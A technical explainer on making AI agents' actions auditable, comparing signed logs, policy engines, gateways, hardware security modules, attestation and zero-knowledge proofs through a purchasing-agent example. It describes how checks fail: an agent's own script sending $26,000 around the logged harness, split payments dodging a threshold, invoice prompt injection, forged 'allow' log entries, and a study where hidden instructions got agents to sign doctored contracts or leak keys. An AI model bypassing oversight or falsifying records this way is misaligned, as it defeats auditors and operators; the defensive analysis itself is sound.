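# Signed logs, outside witnesses and remote attestation: AI governance evidence between software-only checks and dedicated security hardware

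## What has to be proved, to whom, and against whom

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model proposes an action, known as a tool call, such as looking up an invoice or paying one, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments. A customer, a bank or a court may therefore later want to know what an agent did and whether it kept to the rules. They have only records to go on, and usually the software that drove the agent also wrote those records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software.

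Cryptography, outside parties and special processor features can each make such records more convincing, but in different respects. Treating them as weaker and stronger versions of the same thing causes a lot of confusion.

### A firm, an agent and 400 large payments

Take a firm whose agent handles purchasing. The agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls a month, about 23 a minute around the clock. Most of them look something up. Suppose that 400 are payments above $10,000. The firm tells its customers that it checks every payment above $10,000 against its payment policy before the money leaves. The parties are these:

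- The operator is the firm, which runs the agent and makes the claim.
- The agent is the model together with its instructions and tools.
- The harness is the program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. The policy check often runs inside the same process.
- The auditor is anyone outside the firm who must judge the claim from records: a customer's accountant, an insurer, a regulator.
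- The cloud provider rents the firm its machines and can physically reach them.
- The chip maker designed the processors in those machines and vouches for them with certificates.

The firm's bank plays no part in running the agent, but it keeps a statement of what it paid out.

Nobody can check the firm's claim in its loose form. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls for four things to be specified before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule that turns records into a verdict. For the firm, the policy might be payment policy version 3, and the scope might be all payments above $10,000 that the agent sent in September 2026. The records would be the harness's log of check results and the bank's statement. The rule would be that each such payment on the statement needs an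 earlier "allow" result in the log for the same payee and amount. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but leaves open which records settle which claim.

An auditor who applies the rule can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. One genuine payment without a check is enough to contradict the claim, provided that the record of checks is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence about all 400 payments and evidence that there were no others.

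### Three adversaries

Suppose that on 20 September an outsider breaks into the machine that runs the harness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) assumes that from then on this attacker can edit, delete or reorder log entries, or show different histories to different readers. A good design protects what the harness wrote before the break-in, but it cannot guarantee that later entries are true, because the attacker now decides what the harness writes.

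The agent itself may misbehave. It might follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice, or split one payment of $18,000 into two of $9,000. The cause need not be malice. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists misconfiguration, hallucination and defective tools alongside malicious objectives. One difficulty is that the component under examination may also be the one that reports the action.

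An operator that wants to hide something does not need to break in, because it holds the signing keys, administers the machines and chooses what the auditor receives. Designs differ on whether they try to defend against this adversary. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a trusted core for recording agents' actions, does not cover anyone with root access, meaning full administrative control of the machine. Such a person can stop the recording process, alter the storage and rebuild the cryptographic structure on top of it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) instead assumes that the adversary controls the runtime, the network path and all of the operator's own monitoring. It has the services that the agent calls sign receipts with their own keys, which fails if every one of those services colludes with the operator.

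Claims that a technique is "ready" often depend on whom it has to work against. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds commercial technology in production behind fifteen of them. But they are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A hostile deployer can subvert attestation or lie about which model it runs, and Ansari rates no mechanism adequate against a hostile deployer with the resources of a state.

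An intruder with root access has the operator's powers, but only from the day of the break-in. If the firm sent a short fingerprint of its log to an outside party before the break-in, the intruder cannot take it back. But the operator could have planned the deception before the first entry. The same log can therefore satisfy the firm's security team, who fear intruders and trust their colleagues, while giving an outside auditor little more than the firm's word.

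### Hashes, signatures, Merkle trees and secure hardware

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one digit of a payment changes the output completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. An auditor who kept the hash of a file from September can therefore tell in December whether the file has changed. The hash must come from the auditor's own records or from someone the firm does not control, because whoever edits the file can also compute a new hash.

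A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The check identifies a key, but linking that key to a particular person or program takes further evidence, and a valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest.

A Merkle tree commits to many entries with a single hash. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With $h_i$ as the hash of entry $i$, four entries give the root

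$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. To show that a particular payment is in the tree, the firm hands over that entry and one neighbouring hash per level, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. A month of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 levels, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, so the proof takes 640 bytes and discloses none of the other payments. A checkpoint is a short signed hash of this kind that commits to the whole log up to a given entry.

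Secure hardware is a loose name for several devices with different jobs. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that holds signing keys and uses them without releasing them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent function in firmware, that combines hashes of the software a machine loads and signs the result. Other components have to supply the hashes. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates code, or in some designs a whole virtual machine, from the rest of the machine. TPMs and TEEs both support remote attestation, a signed report on which software a machine loaded. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the usual reference architecture, divides the work among an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that compares it with known good values, and a relying party that acts on the result. An endorser,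 here the chip maker, vouches for the attester. In the example, the rented machine is the attester and the auditor is the relying party.

### Six things a record may have to show

Brömme argues that one should ask which property evidence supports, by which mechanism, under which assumptions and against which threat, and that asking whether it is "verifiable" in general is unproductive. For the payment claim, six properties are worth separating. In each case below, one of them fails while the auditor's copy of the log could satisfy the other five.

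*Who signed it.* The harness and three administrators share one signing key. September's log is accurate in every detail, but the auditor can't tell from the signature which of the four recorded the "allow" result for a $48,000 payment. Organisations also commonly share the credentials that programs use to log in to services. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys.

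*Integrity* means that the entry has not changed since the harness wrote it. On 3 September the check returned "deny" for a payment. In October an administrator changes the entry to "allow" and has the harness sign the log again with its genuine key. The new signature verifies even though the entry has changed. Quietly correcting a misspelt payee also breaks integrity, even though it makes the entry accurate, because the entry is no longer the one the harness wrote in September.

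The firm also has to prove *that all readers see the same version* of its log. It might give its auditor the full log and its insurer a copy that omits one embarrassing payment. Both copies would carry valid signatures, and nothing in the auditor's copy, even if it is complete and true, would reveal that the other exists. This is called equivocation. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), an internet standard for registers of signed statements, defines it as giving different readers inconsistent proofs about what is at one position in a log.

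*Completeness* means that nothing is missing from the log. Suppose the agent writes a small script that calls the bank directly and sends $26,000 by a route the harness does not log. Every entry in the log is still true, signed and unaltered, but hashing cannot recover an event that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals.

Zhao and colleagues prove the point in a simple model where the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. For example, the agent might have made 399 large payments in September, all checked by the firm, or it might have made those and one more, unchecked, which the harness omitted. The harness's log, including its signatures, would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both. Either definite verdict would be wrong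 in one case, so "undecidable" is the only safe answer until someone brings in a record from another writer.

For the practical version of this problem, Brömme proposes the ratio $C = M/N$, where $N$ is the number of events expected from an independent source and $M$ is the number of those with a validated record. If the bank's statement lists 400 large payments and the log holds checks for 399 of them, $C$ is 0.9975 and the firm has to explain the missing check. If the auditor instead counts the payments in the log itself, the missing one is left out of $N$ too, and $C$ is 1. Even with an independent source, a $C$ of 1 can miss events, because a payment through a second bank would appear in neither record.

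The evidence has to show which software ran. For example, an engineer deploys a build of the policy check with the threshold mistakenly set to $100,000. The check returns "allow" for the $48,000 payment, and the harness accurately records that result, but the firm never applied version 3 of its policy. Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature proves that a key held by the running software produced the record, but doesn't show what that software was.

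One thing to be proved is that an entry is true. The approved build reads an invoice for 9,900 pounds, loses the currency, and records a payment of $9,900 that needs no check, when the payment was in fact well above $10,000. The right software wrote a complete log, signed it, and showed everyone the same unaltered copy, and nobody attacked anything, but one entry is still false.

A seal doesn't reveal deliberate false entries either. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, so that each entry carried the hash of the one before it. They then made aider falsify the record: in 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The test shows that a valid chain can contain false entries, but it was a constructed test on a single harness, so it doesn't indicate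 how often records are false in practice.

### No single scale from weak to strong

The question is which of these six properties an operator can show to an outside auditor, and against which of the three adversaries, without buying and running HSMs. An HSM mostly strengthens the proof of who signed, because nobody can copy the key out of it. It doesn't check whether an entry is true, so it would still sign the one about the 9,900 "dollars".

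Plain logs, signed logs, signed logs with outside witnesses and special hardware can be roughly ranked in that order, from weakest to strongest, for integrity alone. Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. But integrity is one of five dimensions in their framework, and they stress that each can fail while the others hold. In the payment example, a signed log of the highest grade omits the $26,000 that left through the agent's own script, while an ordinary bank statement shows it. The bank statement does not help with a million lookups, though, and does not show which build of the policy check ran.

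Even a perfect hardware attestation does not show whether anyone authorised the payment. Sokolov wants it bound to the record of authorisations, which cannot by itself show that the platform was genuine. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, likewise treats verified hardware as insufficient for governing an agent. The ranking also changes with the adversary. If an outsider holds a checkpoint of the log, the firm cannot rewrite September's entries in October without detection, but the checkpoint does not help with a payment the firm never logged.

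Remote attestation is still a middle option in terms of what the operator must own, rather than how much it proves. It sits between software checks, which rest on the operator's word, and dedicated key hardware or cryptographic proofs of computation. It depends on hardware features such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but these are built into server processors, and cloud providers rent out machines that have them. The firm buys no device, and its staff do not handle the key that signs the report.

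In exchange, the auditor has to trust the chip maker's endorsements and the independence of whoever appraises the report. Sokolov concedes that attestation changes whom the auditor must trust but doesn't remove the need for trust. The report also covers only what somebody chose to measure. If the policy check reads its threshold from a settings file outside the measured software, and that file sets the threshold at $100,000, the machine will still attest to the approved build while letting through everything under that amount.

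## Checks that run inside the agent's own process

The cheapest way for the firm to apply its payment policy is to put the check in the same program that runs the agent. The usual tool is a policy engine, software that compares a proposed action with written rules and returns a decision. Microsoft released a free one in April 2026 as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which is open source and also covers agents' identities, resource limits and audit logs. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an engine that intercepts each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. The toolkit is a good case study, partly because Microsoft also publishes a list of what the toolkit does not do.

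### One payment through the engine

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $48,000 to a supplier that isn't on the firm's approved list. Version 3 of the firm's policy allows payments above $10,000 only to suppliers on that list.

Without the toolkit, the harness would pass the agent's request straight to the payment tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between the two. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a call runs. The toolkit therefore connects at points where agent frameworks already let other code run. In LangChain, a popular framework, it uses callbacks, which are functions that the framework runs at set moments. The harness passes the proposed payment to the engine and waits for the result.

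From version 5.0, the toolkit takes its policy layer from the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format that specifies when a host program must consult a policy and what information it must supply. Microsoft's announcement of ACS lists eight points: startup, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, the final output, and shutdown. Before the payment runs, the harness supplies a snapshot that can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals. ACS puts the snapshot into a standard form, adds findings from any classifiers or other services the firm has set up, and runs the firm's rules on the result. The payee is not on the approved list, so the engine returns "deny". The other possible results are "allow", "warn" and "escalate".

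Under Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the engine only returns a verdict, and the host, here the harness, is responsible for enforcing it. In this case the harness drops the call, so the payment tool never runs.

In the sample code of Microsoft's *Audit and Compliance* tutorial, a program logs the type of event, the agent's identifier, the verdict, the resource and the outcome. The log adds a unique identifier, the time and a SHA-256 hash of the entry. The sample keeps this log in memory, and the same program then checks it for alterations. The program supplies the verdict and the outcome as plain values, so if it passes in "allow", the entry contains "allow".

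### What the check does well

A log can help only after a bad payment, whereas the engine stops the payment. The engine is also much harder to manipulate than the model. The model receives its instructions and the supplier's invoice in the same stream of text, so a sentence hidden in the invoice may override an instruction. The engine applies a rule that compares the payee with a list, and persuasive wording in the invoice doesn't affect that comparison.

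The engine also gives the same verdict for the same input. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders. A Python program and a Node program load the same rules, submit the same message and both get "deny". Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, requires the toolkit's versions in five programming languages to follow the same evaluation rules. An auditor with the rule files and the saved input can therefore rerun a decision to see what the engine returns, but the rerun can't show that the firm consulted the engine in September.

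The "same input" to the fixed rules includes the classifiers' findings, which may vary between runs if one of the classifiers is a language model. The verdict also depends on what the harness puts in the snapshot. When the agent splits an $18,000 payment into two of $9,000, a rule can catch the split only if the snapshot includes the earlier payment and the rule adds the two together.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect when individually permitted actions combine to cause harm. An agent with permission to read the customer database and post on Slack could post the customer list there. The toolkit also doesn't detect false content in a permitted call, so the misread invoice for 9,900 pounds would pass. The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but not the outcome. A bank might still reject an allowed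 payment, so 400 "allow" entries don't prove that 400 payments were made.

A firm can accept these limits of scope if it knows about them. An in-process check is a real control for the rules it has. Nian and colleagues add that enforcement at the moment of action produces structured records for a later audit. There is less evidence on how often the toolkit stops real violations. Microsoft tests it on 30 scenarios and warns on its *Architecture* page against treating the results as universal guarantees.

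### What an outsider cannot learn from it

The auditor can't tell whether the check was on. The toolkit denies an action if it hits an error while evaluating a rule, but it allows everything if nobody has loaded any rules. According to Microsoft, a developer can add the toolkit to an agent, forget the policy files, and still see the status "governed" on the dashboard. A strict mode that denies whatever the rules do not explicitly allow would prevent this. Microsoft also supplies commands that check the setup, but the firm runs them on its own machine and reports the result itself. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists gaps between the documented controls and an organisation's actual deployment among the remaining risks.

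The auditor also can't tell whether every call went through the check. Microsoft puts the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, which runs both the agent's code and the engine's. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that a compromised agent, or any other code inside that boundary, can change the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. They are promoting a rival design, but Microsoft's own description supports them on this point. For example, the engine could not have denied the $26,000 payment, because the agent's script never went through it. Who holds the bank's access key therefore matters. The toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent keeps between tasks, so an agent may still hold a key that its current task doesn't need.

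It is just as hard to establish whether the log is genuine, because the program being examined writes it. One firm could run the engine on all 400 large payments, while another never installs it and at the end of the month runs a small program that writes 400 "allow" entries with plausible times and correct hashes. Both files would pass the integrity check. Microsoft advises sending the log to external storage that accepts new entries but no changes, but this protects entries only after they arrive.

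The menu on Microsoft's *Changelog* page lists design decisions that go beyond the basic setup, on remote attestation and on keeping keys in a TEE. But the shortest setup Microsoft offers developers uses only the policy engine, with no cryptography, so a firm that says it "uses the toolkit" may be running only the policy engine.

### A separate process

The firm can protect the check much better without cryptographic evidence by moving it away from the agent. The smallest move is to run the engine as a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so the agent's code can no longer directly overwrite the rules. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a post by mosiddi on Microsoft's Linux and Open Source Blog, describes a version called a sidecar, in which the engine runs in a second container beside the agent's and the two communicate over the machine's internal network.

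A harness that holds the bank's key can still send the payment without calling the sidecar. Some designs are also less separate than they look. Zou and colleagues found that AIOS, a system for running agents, sits behind a web server but runs its agents inside that same server process, where they can reach its internals directly.

### A container or operating-system boundary

Containers and similar operating system features restrict which files and network addresses a group of processes can reach. Unlike a hook in the harness, the restriction also covers any script the agent writes and starts. If the agent's container had had no route to the bank, the script that sent the $26,000 would have failed.

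For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, with the governance software alongside it. This protects the rest of the firm's machines from the agent but leaves the governance software exposed to it. To protect that software too, the firm has to put a boundary between it and the agent.

An operating system also can't distinguish a $900 transfer from a $48,000 one inside an encrypted connection to the bank. It can only close the connection or leave it open. Zou and colleagues describe the general problem that, at this level, a file write based on sound reasoning looks the same as one based on planted false information. They propose having a policy engine decide what each tool call may do and the operating system enforce the decision. They have not yet measured the design's speed or security under realistic conditions.

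### A gateway on the network path

A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools that every call must pass through. It can read the amount and the payee, as a policy engine can, but it runs outside the agent's reach. The best version also moves the bank's key into the gateway, so the agent cannot pay on its own.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this position and proposes giving the gateway information that ordinary access control lacks, such as whether an instruction came from the agent's principal or from a document the agent retrieved. *Mandato* (2026) describes an MCP gateway in which the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. Coverage then depends on how the firm has connected its systems, rather than on the harness calling the check. Mandato uses certificates to identify the gateway, but a firewall rule or giving only the gateway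 the key can also block direct access.

Experimental evidence supports gateways, with some caveats. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a gateway that denies every call by default. Only the party responsible for the data can make a call eligible, and whoever builds the agent can tighten the rules but not loosen them. The 3,621 trials used four models and imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, agents restrained only by a prompt failed in 57.6% of trials, while agents using the gateway failed in 0.2%.

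The agents also completed fewer requests overall, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, though the share of tasks they completed both safely and usefully rose by 21.8 percentage points in the weighted comparison. In four cases an agent used other information to work out a protected value that the gateway had withheld, and included it in its final answer. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, and the prototype is a simplified version of the company's production system. They did not evaluate production write controls, human approval that survives a delay, or rules that add up several calls. A purchasing agent needs all of these, so the 0.2% figure provides little evidence about payments.

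A gateway can also reverse the dangerous default of the in-process check, which lets an action through when the check is missing. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes this for software releases. The agent's session logs go to a registry outside its reach, and a separate machine blocks the release unless the required records exist. The same design applied to payments would stop a transfer if its check were missing. The paper describes the components but does not report them in operation.

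The operator must still be trusted. Millstone and colleagues explicitly trust the gateway, the platform around it and the people who write its policies, and they exclude any path that bypasses it. In the example, the firm controls all of these, so it can open a second route to the bank, switch the gateway off for an afternoon or edit its log, and the auditor would need some other way to find out. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that Microsoft now surrounds agents with fixed controls, "independent evidence" and containment, and has announced permissions that shrink or expire with the task. This evidence is independent of the agent, but it goes to the customer's own security team, and an outside auditor would need evidence that is also independent of the firm.

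### Does an honest operator need more?

For preventing harm, an honest firm has little use for anything beyond a policy engine, a gateway and a plain log. The policy engine stops bad payments, the gateway closes the side routes, and the staff have no reason to forge the log. Signatures, outside witnesses and attested machines cost money and might not stop any additional bad payments. Customers are better off with a working gateway and a plain log than with a signed record of unchecked payments, so a firm with money for only one of them should buy the gateway.

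But the objection assumes that the firm ran the engine, which the auditor doesn't know. A firm that invented 400 entries can hand over the same rule files, dashboard picture and log as a firm that ran the engine. If the auditor accepts this material from the honest firm, the dishonest one can pass too. None of the sixteen frameworks in the audit by Dai and colleagues keeps a record that would distinguish the two firms.

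An honest firm can also give false evidence without knowing it. The developer who forgot the policy files and the manager who passes on the "governed" status are both honest. After the break-in of 20 September, an honest firm could send its auditor a log that the intruder had edited and vouch for it in good faith.

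## What hardware security modules and proofs of computation add

A hardware security module (HSM) keeps the signing key where nobody can copy it, and a zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider check a computation without repeating it. Both are expensive and offer stronger evidence than a plain log, but neither would expose invented entries. A firm that never ran its policy check can still invent 400 "allow" entries, and so can an intruder who controls its harness.

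### How an HSM handles a key

An HSM is a small computer in a protective case, usually a card inside a server or a box on the network. Programs commonly reach it through PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that hold keys. To set up log signing, an administrator tells the device to create a key pair. The device generates the pair with its own random number generator and keeps the private key. It returns the public key and a handle, a number that refers to the private key but contains no part of it.

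To sign a checkpoint, the harness logs in to the device and sends the key's handle and a hash of the checkpoint. The device computes the signature and returns it. The private key never enters the server's memory, so malware that reads all that memory won't find it. If a program tries to read the private key from the device, the device returns an error. Many HSMs can export a key for backup, but only in an encrypted form that another approved device can load.

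Without a hardware module, the key is usually kept in a file. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe how agent developers have moved keys from plain files to software vaults, and then to isolated containers that receive the key only while running. In all three, the key is in ordinary memory at some point, and anyone who can copy that memory gets the key. This is a bigger risk with an agent than with most programs, because the agent reads text from strangers and can run tools with the same file access it has.

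An auditor can't tell from a public key whether the matching private key is in an HSM or in a text file on a laptop, and without further evidence has to take the firm's word for it. Some HSMs provide that evidence by signing a statement that they generated the key and don't allow its export. An outsider can check the statement using the manufacturer's certificate.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

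FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for products that handle cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues the certificate. The tests cover, among other things, the product's algorithms, its self-tests, who may log in and what they may do, and how the product creates, stores and erases keys.

The standard has four levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection. Level 1 requirements are low enough for a software library to meet. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. At Level 3, opening a cover must erase the keys, and a Level 4 device must detect intrusion attempts from any direction. A certificate applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions in an approved configuration, so the words "FIPS certified" on a sales page don't specify which versions or configuration the certificate covers.

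The certificate doesn't cover the program that sends the hashes, so a Level 4 device stays certified even if it signs entries for an intruder who controls the harness.

### Rented keys, USB modules and TPMs

Large cloud providers rent out key services that run on HSMs shared by many customers. The firm's harness sends its signing requests over the network. Access rules determine which accounts may use which key, and the provider logs each use. The firm whose harness shares a signing key with three administrators could fix that by allowing only the harness's account to sign. An administrator with enough privileges could still change the rule, but the change would appear in the provider's log.

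Some manufacturers also sell HSMs the size of a USB stick. They are slower and hold fewer keys, but they protect a key in the same way. This firm rents its servers, so it has nowhere to plug the stick in. To use one, it would have to run a small machine of its own and keep that machine reachable around the clock.

The TPM in an ordinary server can also hold a signing key. Sambrook and Sovio measured about 341 milliseconds per signature on one such chip, against about 1 millisecond for SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM. Computing a million signatures a month would occupy the chip for only about 95 hours, but their complete system handled fewer than 0.5 requests a second with the TPM, and the firm's agent already averages 0.39 calls a second. With 20 agents sharing the chip, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, all because the agent's session expired while it waited.

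Signing one checkpoint a minute avoids the problem, since a month's 43,200 signatures take the chip about four hours. On a rented virtual machine, however, the TPM is usually software run by the cloud provider, so the firm depends on the provider for the TPM too.

### A protected key can sign a false entry

Suppose the firm owns the best HSM on the market when the intruder takes over the harness on 20 September. The intruder adds an "allow" entry to the log for a $48,000 payment that nobody checked. The harness hashes the log and sends the 32-byte hash to the HSM, as it does every minute. The HSM signs the hash, and the auditor later finds a valid signature on a log that includes the intruder's entry.

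Because the private key can't leave the device, that signature shows only that the device signed the hash and that some program with permission asked it to. Nobody can read the payee or the amount from the hash. Sending the device the full entry wouldn't help much, because it has no invoice, policy or bank statement to compare the entry with.

Some HSMs can run a customer's own code, so the firm could move the payment rule inside the device and have it sign "allow" only for payments that pass. This is an improvement, but the harness still supplies the payment details, so it could submit a $9,000 payment for checking and send the bank an order for $48,000. To close that gap, the bank would have to accept only payment orders signed by the device, so that the amount checked is the amount paid. Even then, the payment for the misread invoice, for 9,900 pounds, would go through.

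The HSM does limit the damage from the break-in. An intruder who copies a key from a file can sign from anywhere, as long as people accept that key. If the key is in an HSM, the forging stops when the firm cuts off the intruder's access. But until then the intruder can also sign entries dated 3 September, because the device signs whatever date it receives. Unless someone outside the firm already holds an earlier checkpoint, the auditor can't rely on the older entries either.

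The HSM adds very little protection against a dishonest operator, because the firm is authorized to use its own key and can have the device sign 400 invented entries in a few minutes. The only benefit to the auditor is that the firm can no longer disown an awkward entry by claiming that a thief copied the key.

### Agents that can ask for signatures

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, tested a similar problem with agents that signed documents by calling a keystore as a tool. They hid instructions in the material the agents read, such as one to sign a doctored contract instead of the real one. The researchers told each of the three models they used to follow every instruction it found, so the success rates don't indicate how often such attacks work in practice.

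With the keystore in place and no other checks, the agents signed a document of the attacker's choosing in 18 of 108 trials. In another 36 trials, the hidden text told the agent to print the private key. This worked eight times when the key was in a file and never when it was in the keystore. The keystore therefore prevented key theft in these trials, but not misuse of the key. Security researchers call such misuse a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a component that has it to act on their behalf.

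They propose a set of checks in front of the keystore. The system records the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, and fixed rules limit which tools the agent may call and how many signatures it may request. If the operator knows in advance which document needs signing, it registers the document's hash, and the system rejects anything else. A second language model judges whether each signing request fits what the user asked for, and a person must approve any request without a registered hash. With these checks in place and the correct document's hash registered beforehand, none of the 144 attacks succeeded.

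The second model contributed little to this result. It blocked none of 60 attempts when the substitute for *contract.txt* had the plausible name *contract_v2_final_approved.txt*. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base their guarantee on the registered hash and the human approval. They ran the attacks against SoftHSM, which shouldn't matter much for these results. Their exclusion of attackers who control the operating system matters a lot more, because the intruder of 20 September may well have that control.

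They suggest applying the same idea to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. But a purchasing agent often learns the amount from the invoice, so in practice the firm would have to rely on human approval. For 400 large payments, that means about 13 decisions a day, which is manageable, although people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

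For an outside auditor, these checks have the same weakness as the policy engine, because they run on the firm's machines and the firm reports that they were on. Sambrook and Sovio also warn that if ordinary tools such as Git can use the same key, an agent that can run commands can get signatures without passing any of the checks. The auditor couldn't tell from the signature whether the request had passed them.

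### Proving what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. For a language model, the statement has the form

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $W$ is the model's weights, $x$ the prompt, $r$ the random seed used to choose words, and $y$ the output. The provider publishes a commitment to $W$, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights, and attaches a proof to each output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that anyone can then check the proof, typically within seconds.

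The prover rewrites the model as arithmetic on integers modulo a prime. It turns matrix multiplications into long sums of products, and replaces functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic with lookups in a table. The proof shows that every input-output pair the model used for these functions is in that table. The prover then commits to the intermediate values and shows that they are consistent with each other.

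Much of this work uses the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a large sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} g(x) = v,$$

where $g$ is a polynomial of low degree in $n$ variables. A sum of 32,768 products has $n = 15$. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which should equal the sum over every variable except the first. The verifier confirms that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = v$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the prover to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way. Each round removes one variable, and after 15 rounds only a single value of $g$ is left, which the verifier compares with the commitment.

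If $v$ is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the prover gets away with it in that round only if the random number is one of those points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these numbers from a set of about $2^{124}$ elements and puts the chance of error for the whole interactive proof at $2^{-103}$. In practice the prover derives the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so it can work alone and others can check the result years later.

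A provider can produce a proof of computation on any computer, and even a dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. The verifier has to trust the mathematics, the hash function and the checking software, but not the chip maker.

### How large a model the proofs can handle

Proofs have become much faster since 2024, when zkLLM, an early system for language models, reached 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM's reported time. Solberg gives the figures for his own system, Sable, and for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026.

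| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | by default, one token that follows a 1,024-token window | about 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 windows | about 18.8 MB |

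Each system ran on one GPU, but the GPUs, the arithmetic and the security levels differ, so the results in the table aren't directly comparable. Some tools run into limits even with smaller models. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, a general-purpose tool, couldn't handle layer widths above 512 on a machine with 64 GB of memory.

Proving still adds a large overhead. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time a production server takes to read the same tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, judged DeepProve, another prover for language models, early-stage infrastructure that couldn't simply replace ordinary serving. The later systems are faster, but with overheads this large, that judgement still seems right.

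Proof schemes that require less computation also prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own protocol commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but then opens only the values along a path through the network.

Production servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change with the hardware and with how requests are batched. Sable and FlashProve instead prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which the operator would have to serve in place of the original. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, enough to reveal them after about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose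 weights are already public.

Song's design would check the production model itself by sampling parts of its computation. At the design's default settings, a provider could skip nearly half the work and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

If the purchasing agent used an open model of Sable's size and 4,096 tokens per call, proving all 1,000,000 calls would keep about 36 GPUs busy all month. Proving only the calls behind the 400 large payments is feasible today. It would take one GPU a little over ten hours and produce about 53 GiB of proofs, which an auditor could check in roughly two hours on one processor core. But if the firm rents a closed model, the model's provider would have to produce the proofs, because the firm doesn't have the weights.

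The proof would be less useful to the auditor. It would show which model produced the payment request from a given prompt. That prompt includes the invoice and the tool outputs, and Song explicitly leaves the truth of tool outputs out of scope. For the misread invoice, a valid proof would confirm that the committed model turned 9,900 pounds into $9,900.

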